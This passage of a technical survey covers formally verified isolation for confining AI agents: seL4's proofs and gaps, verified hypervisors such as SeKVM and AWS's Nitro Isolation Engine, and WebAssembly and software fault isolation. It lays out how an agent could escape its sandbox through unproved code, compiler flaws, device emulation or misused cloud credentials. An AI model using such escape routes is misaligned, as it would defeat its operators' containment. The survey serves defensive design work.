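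The proofs also assume that some of the kernel's own code is correct. The seL4 Foundation lists about 340 lines of unproved assembly for 32-bit Arm, with a similar amount for other processors, and about 1,200 lines that run only at startup, compared with roughly 10,000 lines of verified C. The assembly handles entry to and exit from the kernel, accesses the hardware directly, and manages the caches and the processor's store of recent address translations. The proofs assume that all of this works and has no effect on the rest of the kernel. One argument about the kernel's own use of virtual memory also depends partly on people having identified every necessary condition, because the proof checker doesn't check that none is missing.

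The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as the model predicts, with no faults, tampering or Rowhammer attacks. The confidentiality proof assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can pass, but the Foundation says the model leaves out timing. The proof therefore covers only storage that the model describes.

For an agent with a network connection, the assumption about devices may matter most. Network cards and disks often copy data into memory without going through the page tables that keep programs apart, so a driver that gives its card the wrong address can overwrite the kernel. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave correctly, and the seL4 Foundation says that developers must verify the drivers for the proofs to apply. An IOMMU, hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, would contain a faulty driver, but according to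 the Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version takes the IOMMU into account. The network driver in the layout above is therefore part of the trusted computing base unless the operator trusts an unverified IOMMU setup instead.

The record so far matches this division. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, and small defects in every class of code the proofs don't cover. The claim about verified code comes from seL4's own developers, but they also publish defects, including serious ones. Release 16.0.0, dated 22 July 2026, fixed a flaw in cache handling on 32-bit Arm that let a program with enough capabilities crash the kernel. The flaw affected verified configurations too, because the proofs assume that cache handling works.

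The same release fixed a worse flaw on x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make. A hostile guest and a hostile monitor could work together to run their own code with full kernel privilege. So Heiser's argument that a monitor doesn't need to be trusted, because it can't break isolation, was false for the affected versions. Nobody had proved anything about virtual machines on x86. Release 17.0.0 focused on auditing code outside the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the issues.

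### Which versions of seL4 have which proofs

seL4 is verified only in particular configurations on particular processors. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's and Trustworthy Systems' lists with announcements from 2026. "Real-time" refers to a newer version of the kernel with stronger control over processor time.

| Configuration | Can host a Linux guest | C code correct | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code |
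|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since summer 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time | No | Yes, since 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | No | Yes | No | No |

64-bit Arm is the best fit for an agent that needs a Linux guest, because it is the only configuration that can host one and has proofs of both integrity and confidentiality. In March 2026 Heiser expected the confidentiality proof by the middle of the year. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, completed it that summer, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. At the seL4 Summit in September 2026, Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explained that virtual processors had made the proof harder because their contents may stay in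 physical registers when the kernel switches to another program. The team needed new proof techniques to handle this.

The proofs assume that the code that switches the registers is correct, and the July release also fixed a flaw in that code. On Arm processors in hypervisor mode, one register could carry a value over from one guest to another. The Foundation rated the flaw as medium because it affected only that register and required precise timing.

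x86 is in a much weaker position, although many servers use it. seL4 can run virtual machines on x86, but only with features switched on that the verified configuration leaves out. An operator who put agents in Linux guests on an ordinary x86 server would be using a small, well-designed kernel without a proof of its isolation.

All the proofs so far cover only a single processor core, so a verified seL4 would leave 63 cores of a 64-core server unused. The main plan for supporting more cores is a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel with its own share of memory. Heiser lists its verification as in progress. At the summit, Scott Brookes of Riverside Research presented a prototype of a different design, in which one core runs the kernel and the others forward their system calls to it. He had only a preliminary idea of how to prove it correct.

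The real-time version can cap the processor time each program uses. In Heiser's example, an Ethernet driver may run for 2 microseconds in every 10, or 20% of the processor's time. An operator could cap an agent's guest in the same way without giving it a fixed slot in a rotation. Heiser expected the verification of this version to finish in 2027. Proofcraft has since proved its functional correctness on RISC-V, and the proof for 64-bit Arm was still under way in July 2026.

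### Proofs about the programs on top

The checker in the example runs outside the kernel, so it needs its own proof. That proof has to rely on statements about what the checker's system calls do, for instance that a signal reaches the driver and leaves the checker's memory unchanged. seL4's reference manual contains such statements, but the kernel's formal specification describes the state of the whole kernel, and someone has to derive the simpler statements from it. Sison (*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, 2026) calls this a "long-unbridged kernel–userland gap" and says that what developers would expect from the manual is "not quite yet what's been proved".

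Michal Podhradsky of the company Galois described at the seL4 Summit how his team verified an existing Ethernet driver written in C. The team had to replace the seL4 system calls with stand-ins and write minimal specifications for them. The driver proof therefore depends on those specifications matching the kernel, which the seL4 proof does not establish. If a specification is mistaken, the combined system could be wrong even though both proofs are valid.

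Heiser's group develops LionsOS, whose small components and fixed connections make such proofs more manageable. Tools distribute the capabilities, so developers never handle them directly. Each policy, such as how programs share a network card, is in one replaceable module. LionsOS already runs real systems, including the seL4 project's website.

The group is also developing Pancake, a programming language designed to make verification easier, and has begun rewriting LionsOS components in it. A proof about a driver also requires a description of the device, and manufacturers' datasheets are often incomplete or wrong. At the summit, Liam Murphy described how the group avoids datasheets by deriving specifications from the hardware design of its own open-source chip. This method doesn't work for commercial network cards whose designs are secret. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to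 finish in 2027.

In November 2025, Trustworthy Systems released an early version of a LionsOS firewall that could serve as a checker. *TS News* (2025) describes it as a proof of concept with very limited functions. Each of its modules runs in its own address space. Unlike a firewall, an agent's checker would have to understand requests to particular services and manage passwords.

### Running agents on seL4 today

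With the existing proofs, an operator could build a modest version of the example. It would run on one core of a 64-bit Arm board, with a separate scheduling domain for each agent. The language model could run on another machine and communicate through the checker. The operator would have to write the checker, supply or verify a network driver, and trust the compiler, the startup code and the hardware. This seems feasible for a few agents that handle valuable secrets.

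A cloud service would need much more. The Arm systems listed in the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* are mostly development boards, such as the Raspberry Pi and Nvidia's Jetson. Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality, a European hosting company, explained at the summit that developers set seL4's memory layout on Arm when they compile it, but an Arm server provides its layout only when it boots. He proposed moving decisions about memory layout out of the kernel into a separate program that runs first.

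Agent services also create and delete sandboxes constantly, which conflicts with a design that fixes every component in advance. Carrels, a research system from Heiser's university, extends LionsOS with containers that an operator can start, stop and move while the system runs. Guangtao Zhu, who presented it at the summit, reported low overhead in preliminary tests and described large servers as an underexplored use of seL4. Another project there has extended LionsOS to run Windows and desktop Linux as guests on x86. Agents could then use ordinary software, but seL4's isolation has not been proved on x86.

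Neutrality's Atoll may be the closest thing to a verified cloud for agents. The company says it is extending seL4's correctness proof and hardware support so that different customers' workloads can share ordinary servers, with a mathematical proof that they are isolated from each other. Neutrality describes Atoll as a general hosting platform, but it could run agents.

There seems to be no public example of anyone confining AI agents with seL4. Agents were discussed at the 2026 summit as engineering tools. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University described agents that help write and verify components for seL4 systems. Developers who want to confine agents use software that already runs on their servers. For example, in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) run three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes, and also use gVisor to sandbox the language models and the agents'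 chat server.

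## Verified hypervisors, from SeKVM to Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Cloud companies already use hypervisors to separate their customers, so another way to get a verified boundary could be to shrink the part of a hypervisor that needs a proof. Researchers at Columbia University did this in 2021 with KVM, the hypervisor in Linux. Since June 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) has sold virtual machines that run on a similar, partly verified design. Both designs rely on a processor feature that determines which memory a virtual machine can access.

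### Translating every address twice

A processor handles memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. On a computer without virtual machines, the kernel's page table maps virtual addresses directly to physical memory. Inside a virtual machine, the guest's kernel still has a page table, but the processor translates the resulting address again, using a second table that the hypervisor controls. Arm calls the two translations stage 1 and stage 2.

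Suppose a machine has eight pages of physical memory, numbered 0 to 7. The hypervisor keeps pages 0 and 1, which hold its own data and the second-stage tables. Guest A has three pages, guest B has two, and page 6 is free:

| Guest page | Physical page in A's second table | Physical page in B's second table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | No entry |

A program in guest A reads byte 20 of its page 9, at address 9 × 4,096 + 20 = 36,884. Guest A's kernel has mapped page 9 to guest page 1, so the first translation gives guest address 4,116. The second table maps guest page 1 to physical page 2, so the processor reads physical address 8,212.

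Suppose an agent takes over A's kernel and tries to read physical page 5, which belongs to B. It can change the first table so that page 9 points to guest page 5. But A's second table has no entry for guest page 5, so the processor stops the access and switches to the hypervisor. Whatever the agent writes in the first table, the second leads only to physical pages 2, 4 and 7.

If R_A is the set of physical pages in A's second table and R_B the set in B's, the tables keep the guests apart when:

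- R_A ∩ R_B = ∅;
- neither set contains page 0 or page 1.

The second condition stops guests from rewriting the second-stage tables.

A single wrong entry in a guest's second-stage table can break the isolation, and a hypervisor changes entries whenever it assigns or reclaims memory. It also has to erase a page before passing it from one guest to another. Devices bypass the guests' tables, so their memory access needs separate limits. Hafnium, another hypervisor for Arm processors, isolates its guests by managing their second-stage tables and restricts devices with IOMMUs.

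### A small core that checks a large hypervisor

Maintaining these tables takes little code. Most of a hypervisor's code chooses which free page to hand out, schedules virtual processors, emulates devices, and starts or moves virtual machines. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li et al.) counts more than two million lines in KVM and the surrounding Linux kernel.

SeKVM, a verified version of KVM, and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine both put the code that enforces isolation in a small core with the highest hardware privilege. The rest of the hypervisor runs with less privilege and can't reach a guest's private memory. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* traces the idea to John Rushby, who coined the term "separation kernel" in 1981. A separation kernel keeps compartments apart, and other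 software makes all the decisions about what to separate and how to share resources.

In the example, suppose guest B touches its page 2, which has no entry yet. SeKVM handles this in four steps:

1. The processor switches to the core, which saves B's registers in memory that the rest of the hypervisor cannot read.
2. The rest of the hypervisor chooses free page 6 and proposes it to the core.
3. The core checks that page 6 has no other owner and that no other party's device can still access it. It removes the page from the rest of the hypervisor's own table, records B as the owner, and adds the entry 2 → 6 to B's table.
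4. The core restores B's registers, and B continues.

If a bug or an attacker causes the rest of the hypervisor to propose page 7 instead, the core finds that A owns that page and rejects the request. The design protects B's data, but an attacker who controls the rest of the hypervisor could still stop B from running by denying it memory or processor time.

### SeKVM

Li and colleagues split the Arm version of KVM into a trusted core, KCore, and untrusted services, KServ, which include the entire host Linux kernel. KCore has about 3,800 lines of C and assembly, plus about 10,100 lines from HACL*, a separately verified cryptographic library. They changed only about 1,500 lines of existing KVM code to make the split.

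The team used the proof assistant Coq to show that KCore refines a specification with 20 hypercalls (requests to a hypervisor) and five fault handlers. They then used the specification to prove noninterference and integrity for each guest's private data against KServ and the other guests. The theorem holds for any behaviour of KServ, so guests' private data stays safe even if an attacker controls the host's Linux kernel.

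Multiple processor cores made the proof harder. Suppose a faulty KCore, while adding 2 → 6 to B's table, first writes 2 → 7 and then corrects it. A lock stops other KCore code from interfering, and the final table is correct. But the hardware that translates addresses does not check the lock. If B has a second virtual processor running on another core, that processor can read A's page 7 before the correction.

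Li and colleagues say earlier proof methods would have accepted the faulty version as equivalent to the correct one. Their method also compares the values that other cores could observe while the code runs. In the correct version, those cores can observe no entry and then page 6. The faulty version also lets them observe page 7, which the specification doesn't allow, so the proof fails.

Ordinary noninterference would also rule out a network connection, because a guest sends its packets through KServ, so what KServ observes depends on the guest's data. Li and colleagues therefore replace deliberately shared data in the model with numbers from a "data oracle", a function that depends only on the reader's own state. The shared data then can't make two runs look different to KServ, and any remaining difference is an unintended leak. The proof assumes that guests encrypt their network and disk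 traffic, and does not cover a guest that gives away its own secrets.

The proofs exposed bugs in earlier versions of SeKVM. For example, when KServ proposed a 2 MB page, KCore checked the owner of only the first of the 512 small pages inside it, which could have let KServ reach a guest's memory. The team found most of the bugs while proving noninterference. Proving refinement alone had not revealed them because the specification allowed the insecure behaviour.

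On an eight-core Arm server, basic operations took 17% to 28% more processor cycles in SeKVM than in unmodified KVM. For example, a switch from the guest to the hypervisor and back rose from 2,896 cycles to 3,720. Real programs slowed down less because they spend most of their time on other work. In most tests, which included compiling Linux and running web servers and databases, SeKVM performed about as well as unmodified KVM and was less than 10% slower than running without a virtual machine. SeKVM fell furthest behind KVM when sending large amounts of data, because the guest had to call KCore to share each packet.

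Li and colleagues also measured the slowdown from removing features that verified systems often lack. When they limited each guest to one processor and switched off large pages and a faster method of device access, many tests ran more than four times slower than on SeKVM. Such slowdowns matter for agents that compile code or run test suites, and they make the single-core limit of seL4's proofs a serious drawback.

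SeKVM's guarantees depend on the compiler, the machine model and Coq, and the threat model excludes side channels. The team did not formally connect the proofs for C, assembly and the cryptographic library. Arm processors may also reorder a program's memory accesses. *Formalization of security* (2026), a survey, lists proofs of confidentiality and integrity for a model of KVM both with and without such reordering.

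The theorem leaves a larger gap for an operator who wants to confine an agent, because it protects guests' data from a hostile KServ but does not prove that a guest can't take over KServ. An agent could exploit a flaw in KServ's device emulation to run code in the host's Linux kernel, with access to the host's disks and network. It still couldn't read other guests' private memory, but it would have left its sandbox. In the seL4 layout described earlier, the same kind of flaw would give the agent only the few capabilities of its own guest's monitor.

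### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS rents out virtual machines, called instances, through its EC2 service. The Nitro Hypervisor has isolated instances from one another since 2017, but it also contains device drivers and business logic, and according to Amazon Science its developers did not design it for verification. AWS therefore wrote a new hypervisor core, the Nitro Isolation Engine, for its Arm-based Graviton5 processor.

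The engine sits beneath the Nitro Hypervisor and controls the second-stage tables. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes it as the only component that mediates access to customer data, including guests' memory, processor registers and devices. The Nitro Hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it no longer has its hardware privilege and must call the engine for any operation on a guest's state. AWS announced the engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026. It is always on for Graviton5 instances.

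AWS wrote the engine in Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors. The engine uses only a subset of the language, μRust, which omits features that complicate proofs, such as dynamic dispatch (choosing which function to call while the program is running). The verifiers defined the meaning of μRust programs directly in the logic of Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that seL4's developers also used. A statement about the engine's code is therefore an ordinary mathematical statement in that logic. The proofs apply to the running engine only if these definitions match what Rust actually does.

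Each function has a contract of the form {P} c {Q}. If the system's state satisfies the precondition P, the code c must finish, and the resulting state must satisfy the postcondition Q. One contract covers a virtual processor's request to be switched on. A processor that can make a request must already be on, so the engine must return the error code "AlreadyOn" and leave everything else unchanged.

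"Everything else unchanged" would be tedious to prove separately for every piece of memory. The verifiers write their contracts in separation logic, where P ∗ R means that P and R describe two parts of memory that do not overlap. A rule of this logic allows them to conclude:

- if {P} c {Q} holds, then {P ∗ R} c {Q ∗ R} holds too.

For example, if P describes B's second-stage table and R describes A's, a proof that a function correctly updates B's table also shows that the function leaves A's unchanged.

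To prove a contract, the verifiers work out the code's weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition that guarantees the desired result. For x + y, the condition is that the sum must not overflow. Having to prove this would have exposed the faulty memory check from earlier, where a guest could make the sum wrap around.

### Confidentiality and integrity in the engine

For the security theorems, the verifiers use a simpler specification in which each hypercall is a single step, and they connect it to the detailed contracts by refinement. They state confidentiality one step at a time. If s ≈ t means that an observer cannot tell states s and t apart, every step must satisfy this condition:

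- if s ≈ t, and the step takes s to s′ and t to t′, then s′ ≈ t′.

By induction, an observer who can't distinguish two states at the start can't distinguish them later either.

The engine's theorem exempts information that the rules allow to leave a guest. The integrity theorem states that operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of another. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), the announcement to researchers, reports separate proofs for the locks and barriers that coordinate the processor's cores, made with the tools Iris and Verus.

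SeKVM's example of a briefly wrong table entry shows why this coordination matters. On a processor with 192 cores, treating a hypercall as a single step is safe only if no other core can observe a harmful intermediate state. Amazon Science says future posts will explain how the team reasons about concurrent code.

### How much of the engine the proofs cover

Mulligan's announcement in December 2025 claimed functional correctness for "all operations", with virtual machine creation, memory mapping and the handling of failed memory accesses as examples. Chong, Dockins and colleagues used similar words in the abstract of their talk at ITP 2026, a conference on interactive theorem proving, but the same abstract also gives a narrower account of what the proofs currently cover:

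| What a guest does | Part of the engine | Proof as of ITP 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts, runs and shuts down | Core hypercalls for managing virtual machines | Yes |
| Switches a virtual processor on or off | Guest power management | Yes |
| Makes a memory access that fails | Abort handling | In part |
| Receives interrupts | Virtual interrupt controller | Not yet |
| Uses a device such as a network card | PCI device management | Not yet |

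The proof grew from about 260,000 lines in December to about 330,000 in 2026, so its coverage is unlikely to have shrunk. In the first announcement, "all operations" probably meant the operations the team had specified so far. Saidi's description from June is closer to the ITP list. He writes that the verification covers the hypercalls for bringing up, running and tearing down a virtual machine, and that isolation holds for any sequence of events within that coverage.

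Even a few unverified operations can undermine isolation, because the proof for each verified operation assumes that earlier operations left the tables in a valid state. One faulty PCI operation could give a device access to another guest's memory, and the verified operations would then start from a state that the proof doesn't cover. Hostile guests may also be able to send unusual requests to the virtual interrupt controller. Rust's own checks and AWS's testing reduce these risks but don't prove isolation.

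Saidi lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the assumptions. seL4 on 64-bit Arm also depends on its compiler and hardware, but its proofs are more complete than those for AWS's engine. AWS is ahead on deployment because its engine already runs on large commercial servers.

### Whether outsiders can inspect the proofs

InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Fifth-Generation Graviton Processor with M9g Instances* (2026) reported that AWS would give customers access to the engine's implementation and proofs. When the engine became generally available in June, Saidi said AWS still planned to provide this access, now to third parties, but gave no date.

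AWS has open-sourced AutoCorrode, the library the team used for its Rust proofs, so other researchers can examine and reuse the method. At PLDI 2026, a programming languages conference, the team offered a tutorial with exercises taken from the project. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists a 2026 white paper on the engine as "open for public review", and Saidi refers readers to that white paper for the assumptions. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the Nitro System's architecture in 2023, before the engine existed.

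Once AWS releases the proofs, running the proof checker should be easy. NWQuantum's *Isabelle/HOL*, a copy of an article from Amazon, reports that an ordinary laptop checked the quarter-million-line version in half an hour. Reviewers would need far longer to decide whether the specification describes the isolation customers want and whether the processor model matches Graviton5. Until reviewers can read the specification and the model, customers have to accept AWS's account of what the theorems mean.

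### VeriSMo and guests that distrust their host

With SeKVM and Amazon's engine, customers have to trust a core that the cloud provider runs. Confidential virtual machines are meant for customers who don't want to trust the provider's hypervisor at all. On AMD processors with the SEV-SNP feature, the hardware encrypts each guest's memory with a separate key and records which guest owns each page.

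Such a guest can no longer rely on the hypervisor for security services, so it needs its own module to provide them. *VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) is a verified module of this kind, written in Rust. It runs inside the virtual machine with more privilege than the guest's operating system. The team proved that the module is functionally correct and that it protects the virtual machine's confidentiality and integrity against a hypervisor that may interrupt the module at any time, although the hypervisor can still shut the machine down. During this work, they found a subtle confidentiality requirement that AMD had overlooked in its own module.

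VeriSMo mainly protects a guest from its host, whereas an agent sandbox has to protect the host and other guests from the guest running the agent. VeriSMo could still help protect secrets, because the module can create an encryption key that it never reveals to the guest's operating system. An agent that took over the guest could not copy the key, but it could use the module to encrypt or decrypt data with it.

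### Running agents on Graviton5

AWS markets Graviton5 for AI agents. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026) reports that Meta has committed to tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for its agents, and that Uber and Snowflake are also deploying the processor for agents. InfoQ considers the verified boundary a stronger guarantee for untrusted agent code than any competing cloud instance offers, which seems fair for the operations the proof covers. A customer who runs one agent per Graviton5 instance already has a partly verified sandbox in a commercial cloud, though the proof covers only the isolation between instances.

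Such an agent could read another customer's memory only if it found a flaw in an unproved part of the engine, or if the compiler, the hardware or another assumption of the proof failed. It might also try to take over the Nitro Hypervisor, which the published theorems do not appear to rule out, since they concern the state of guests. The agent would gain less from this than from taking over SeKVM's host kernel, because the Nitro Hypervisor has no shell and AWS moves networking and storage to separate hardware cards, according to Wilson.

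An agent may not need to attack the hypervisor. If the customer has given it credentials for the AWS account, the agent can ask AWS to start or delete other instances, and the engine will treat the resulting operations as legitimate.

If a customer runs a hundred agents in containers or gVisor on one instance, the engine protects other customers from them but doesn't separate the agents from one another. Firecracker doesn't provide verified separation either. Wilson says that AWS built it with the same "security-first approach", but the 330,000 lines of proof cover only the engine. For the engine to isolate the agents from one another, the customer has to run each one on its own instance.

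The hardware's price shouldn't prevent this. InfoQ cites an analysis in which the new instances cost 9% more than the previous generation and deliver 25% more computing performance. A separate instance could suit a few long-running agents that handle valuable data. It would be less suitable for a service that creates sandboxes for thousands of short tasks, because the customer would lose the quick starts and small memory overhead that AWS built Firecracker to provide.

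## Isolation by compiler: WebAssembly, software fault isolation and verified compilers

A service that starts a sandbox for each of thousands of short tasks needs a boundary that takes fewer resources to create than a virtual machine. Software fault isolation builds the boundary into the program's own machine code. Every memory access must fall inside a fixed region assigned to the program, and every jump must land on an instruction that has passed a check. Programs that must be protected from one another can therefore share a single process. Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022) point out in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* that a call into such a sandbox has little more overhead than an ordinary function call.

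### Forcing an address into a region

Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a system for 64-bit Arm processors, gives each program a region of 4 GiB, or 2^32 bytes. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) describe how it works in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*. The region starts at an address B that is a multiple of 2^32, and one processor register always holds B. Before the program uses an address a, an extra instruction replaces it with

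a′ = B + (a mod 2^32)

The remainder is at least 0 and less than 2^32, so a′ lies in the region for any a. Suppose B = 5 × 2^32 and the program tries to read address 7 × 2^32 + 100, which belongs to the host. The remainder is 100, so the processor reads 5 × 2^32 + 100, inside the program's own region. An address that was already in the region stays the same. A bad pointer can therefore damage only the program's own data.

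An 8-byte read that starts at the region's last byte runs seven bytes past the end. LFI's runtime, the trusted program that loads confined programs and carries out their requests, therefore leaves 4 GiB of addresses unmapped on each side of the region. If a confined program accesses one of these unmapped addresses, the processor stops it. The gaps also protect against misuse of the stack pointer, which some instructions may shift by a small amount as they access memory. A program can move the pointer out of the region this way, but its next access through the pointer falls in a gap, and the processor stops the program.

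Unmapped addresses use no physical memory, but they use up address space. A process with 48-bit addresses has room for 2^48 / 2^33, or about 33,000, such sandboxes if neighbours share a gap. LFI has a second mode that packs them more tightly.

The rule for jumps is easy to enforce on 64-bit Arm, where every instruction is four bytes long and starts at a multiple of four, so no jump can land in the middle of one. A jump could still skip the extra instruction and go straight to the memory access after it. LFI makes this harmless by reserving a register for a′. Only the extra instruction can write to that register, so the register holds a safe address wherever the program jumps.

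On x86, instructions vary in length and can start at any byte, so a jump into the middle of one makes the processor read different, unchecked instructions. PittSFIeld, an early sandboxing system for x86, pads the code so that no instruction crosses a 16-byte boundary, and clears the lowest four bits of every computed jump target. A jump to address 1,003 then goes to 992, where a checked instruction begins. As McCamant (2006) explains in *A Machine-Checked Safety Proof for a CISC-Compatible SFI Technique*, PittSFIeld also keeps each address check in the same 16-byte block as the access it protects, so no jump can skip the check and land on the access. Google later shipped a similar system, Native Client, in its Chrome browser to run compiled code from websites.

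### How WebAssembly confines a program

WebAssembly, or Wasm, is an instruction set for an imaginary processor, designed to let browsers run untrusted code quickly. Compilers can translate C, Rust, Go, Python and many other languages into Wasm. A second compiler then turns the Wasm program, called a module, into machine code for the real processor.

A module refers to its memory by a 32-bit index i, never by a real address. The compiler translates a read at index i into a read at B + i, where B is the start of the module's memory. Since i is between 0 and 2^32 − 1, the read is confined to the 4 GiB starting at B, as in LFI. An instruction may also add a constant to the index, so runtimes reserve more than 4 GiB of address space or insert an extra check.

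Most modules use much less memory than that. Wasm allots memory in units of 64 KiB, so a module with 16 units has 1,048,576 bytes. If the runtime maps only those bytes and leaves the rest of the reserved range unmapped, a read at index 2,000,000 stops the module without any comparison in the code.

Wasm code also cannot refer to an instruction by its address. Within a function, a module can jump only to labels of the blocks and loops that enclose the current instruction. It calls a function chosen at run time through an entry in a table. *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025) adds that Wasm keeps the call stack, which records where each function should return, separate from the values the module computes with.

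### Why the compiler enters the trusted computing base

The Wasm specification guarantees all of this for Wasm instructions, but the processor runs the machine code that the compiler produced. If the compiler gets one address calculation wrong, the module may read or write the host's memory. Ordinary programmers rarely encounter compiler bugs and try to avoid the ones they find, but an attacker who supplies the module can look for a bug and write a program that triggers it.

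The compiler and the code around it can be very large. *Constant-Time Wasmtime, for Real This Time* (2023) reports that Wasmtime, a leading Wasm runtime, and its compiler Cranelift total about 750,000 lines of Rust. That is about 75 times the size of seL4, although errors in many of those lines would not affect isolation.

In April 2026 the Bytecode Alliance, which develops Wasmtime, announced a flaw of this class. On 64-bit Arm, Cranelift translated some memory accesses into code that used the wrong address, and a module could exploit this to escape the sandbox. According to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, a copy of the advisory, the flaw affected only modules that use 64-bit indices, a newer option in Wasm. Unlike a 32-bit index, a 64-bit index can refer to any address, so the compiler has to insert checks. Hosts that kept Wasmtime's default protections against Spectre, a family of attacks on processors,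 were safe. Bosamiya and colleagues list earlier flaws in the Wasm engines of Chrome and Safari, some of which let an attacker run arbitrary code.

Three remedies exist: proving the compiler itself, checking the machine code it produces, and proving each translation faithful to its source.

### Proving the compiler

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof in Coq. For a source program S and the compiled code C, the theorem states:

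- if S has no undefined behaviour and CompCert produces C, then every behaviour of C is one that S permits.

Undefined behaviour is anything for which the C standard sets no requirement, such as writing past the end of an array. The conclusion is refinement, the same relation that connects seL4's code to its specification.

CompCert's proof covers the steps from a parsed C program to a symbolic form of assembly code. It leaves out the preprocessor, part of the parsing, the assembler and the linker. Users must also trust Coq, the models of C and of the processor, and the OCaml compiler that builds CompCert. CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the language ML, has fewer gaps. Its proof extends to the bytes of the machine code, and its developers have compiled the compiler with itself inside a proof assistant, so they do not have to trust another compiler. Researchers have also run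 CakeML programs on a verified processor.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, 2011) describes the best-known test of whether such a proof makes a practical difference. The test used Csmith, which generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour and print a checksum of their variables at the end. Each program must print the same checksum whichever compiler is used, provided the compiler is correct. The team compiled each program with several compilers and settings and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others wrongly.

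Random testing with Csmith found wrong translations in CompCert only in the parts without a proof. In the version under development in early 2011, it found none after about six years of processor time. Random testing cannot show that none exist, but the errors Csmith found in the optimising stages of every other compiler tested were absent from the stages that CompCert's developers had proved. Since Csmith tested all the compilers in the same way, this is strong evidence that the proof was responsible.

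CompCert by itself won't confine hostile code. If an agent writes a C program that overruns an array, CompCert's theorem places no limit on what the compiled code does. CompCert is still useful for compiling an isolation layer whose source has already been proved correct. According to *Formalization of security*, CompCertSFI adds software fault isolation to CompCert, with a proof that the compiled programs obey the sandboxing policy. The difficulty is smaller with Wasm, because its specification defines what almost every program does, including faulty ones. Bosamiya and colleagues note that a proof of this property, together with an ordinary proof of compiler correctness, would establish isolation.

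Their own compiler, vWasm, proves isolation directly. It translates Wasm into x86 machine code, and its theorem, slightly simplified, has this form:

- for every input program, if the compiled code starts in a safe state, it is still in a safe state after n steps, for every n.

A state is unsafe if the code has accessed memory outside its sandbox or done anything else the model forbids. The theorem does not require the machine code to compute what the Wasm program describes, which saves a lot of work. vWasm has three stages. The first translates Wasm into a simpler internal language, the second adds the sandboxing checks, and the third prints assembly code. Only the second needs a proof. Mistakes in the first do not affect safety, because the second makes any code it receives safe. During development, random tests exposed more than 15 errors that could make programs compute wrong results,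 but none compromised the sandbox.

vWasm's trusted computing base consists of the 1,458-line printing stage, the 2,068-line model of x86, the assembler, the proof tool F* with its solver Z3, and OCaml. Bosamiya and colleagues spent about two person-years on vWasm.

A second compiler, rWasm, took only one person-month to develop and has no formal proof. It translates Wasm into Rust and forbids the `unsafe` keyword, which would let the code bypass Rust's memory protection. The Rust compiler then either rejects accesses outside the module's memory or adds checks that stop them at run time. The operator therefore has to trust the Rust compiler, as AWS does for its isolation engine, but not rWasm or the Rust code it generates.

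### Speed of the compiled programs

Bosamiya and colleagues timed both compilers on PolyBench-C, a suite of 30 numerical programs. Code from vWasm ran two to three times faster on average than two Wasm interpreters, but 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than code from other Wasm compilers. The safety checks caused hardly any of this slowdown, since switching off the sandboxing stage changed the running time by only 0.2%. Most of it came from the simple first stage, which developers could improve without changing the proof.

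Code from rWasm was 3% to 26% slower on average than code from three ordinary Wasm compilers, including Wasmtime's. WAVM, the fastest compiler tested, was almost twice as fast as rWasm on average, though rWasm was more than twice as fast on some of the longer programs.

For short tasks, compile time may matter more. The benchmarks took an average of 16 seconds to compile with vWasm and 137 seconds with rWasm, and nearly all of that time went to the standard tools the two compilers call. An agent that writes a small script and runs it once would spend far longer compiling it with rWasm than running it. If many sessions reuse the same code, the operator can compile it once in advance.

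### Checking the machine code

A second remedy leaves the compiler unverified and has a separate, much smaller program inspect its output. If the checker accepts the machine code, the host runs it. Anyone may have produced the code, with any compiler, and the theorem is about the checker:

- if the checker accepts a program, the program never succeeds in accessing memory outside its sandbox.

No checker can decide this correctly for all machine code, so each one accepts only patterns it can recognise as safe and rejects some harmless programs.

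McCamant proved such a theorem for PittSFIeld in 2006, using a simplified processor model with 12 forms of x86 instruction. RockSalt did the same for the rules of Google's Native Client, using a model of x86 in Coq. ARMor, for Arm processors, instead constructs a machine-checked proof for each program. Native Client required developers to use a special compiler that produced easily checked code. VeriWasm's task is harder because it checks code from Lucet, an ordinary Wasm compiler that keeps optimising code after adding the safety checks.

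Bosamiya and colleagues report that VeriWasm missed a real escape flaw in Lucet and Wasmtime because its specification handled the signs of numbers incorrectly. A 32-bit value with its top bit set can be read as either a large positive number or a negative one, and the two readings lead to very different addresses. A checker that has to handle more kinds of code has more places for such a mistake.

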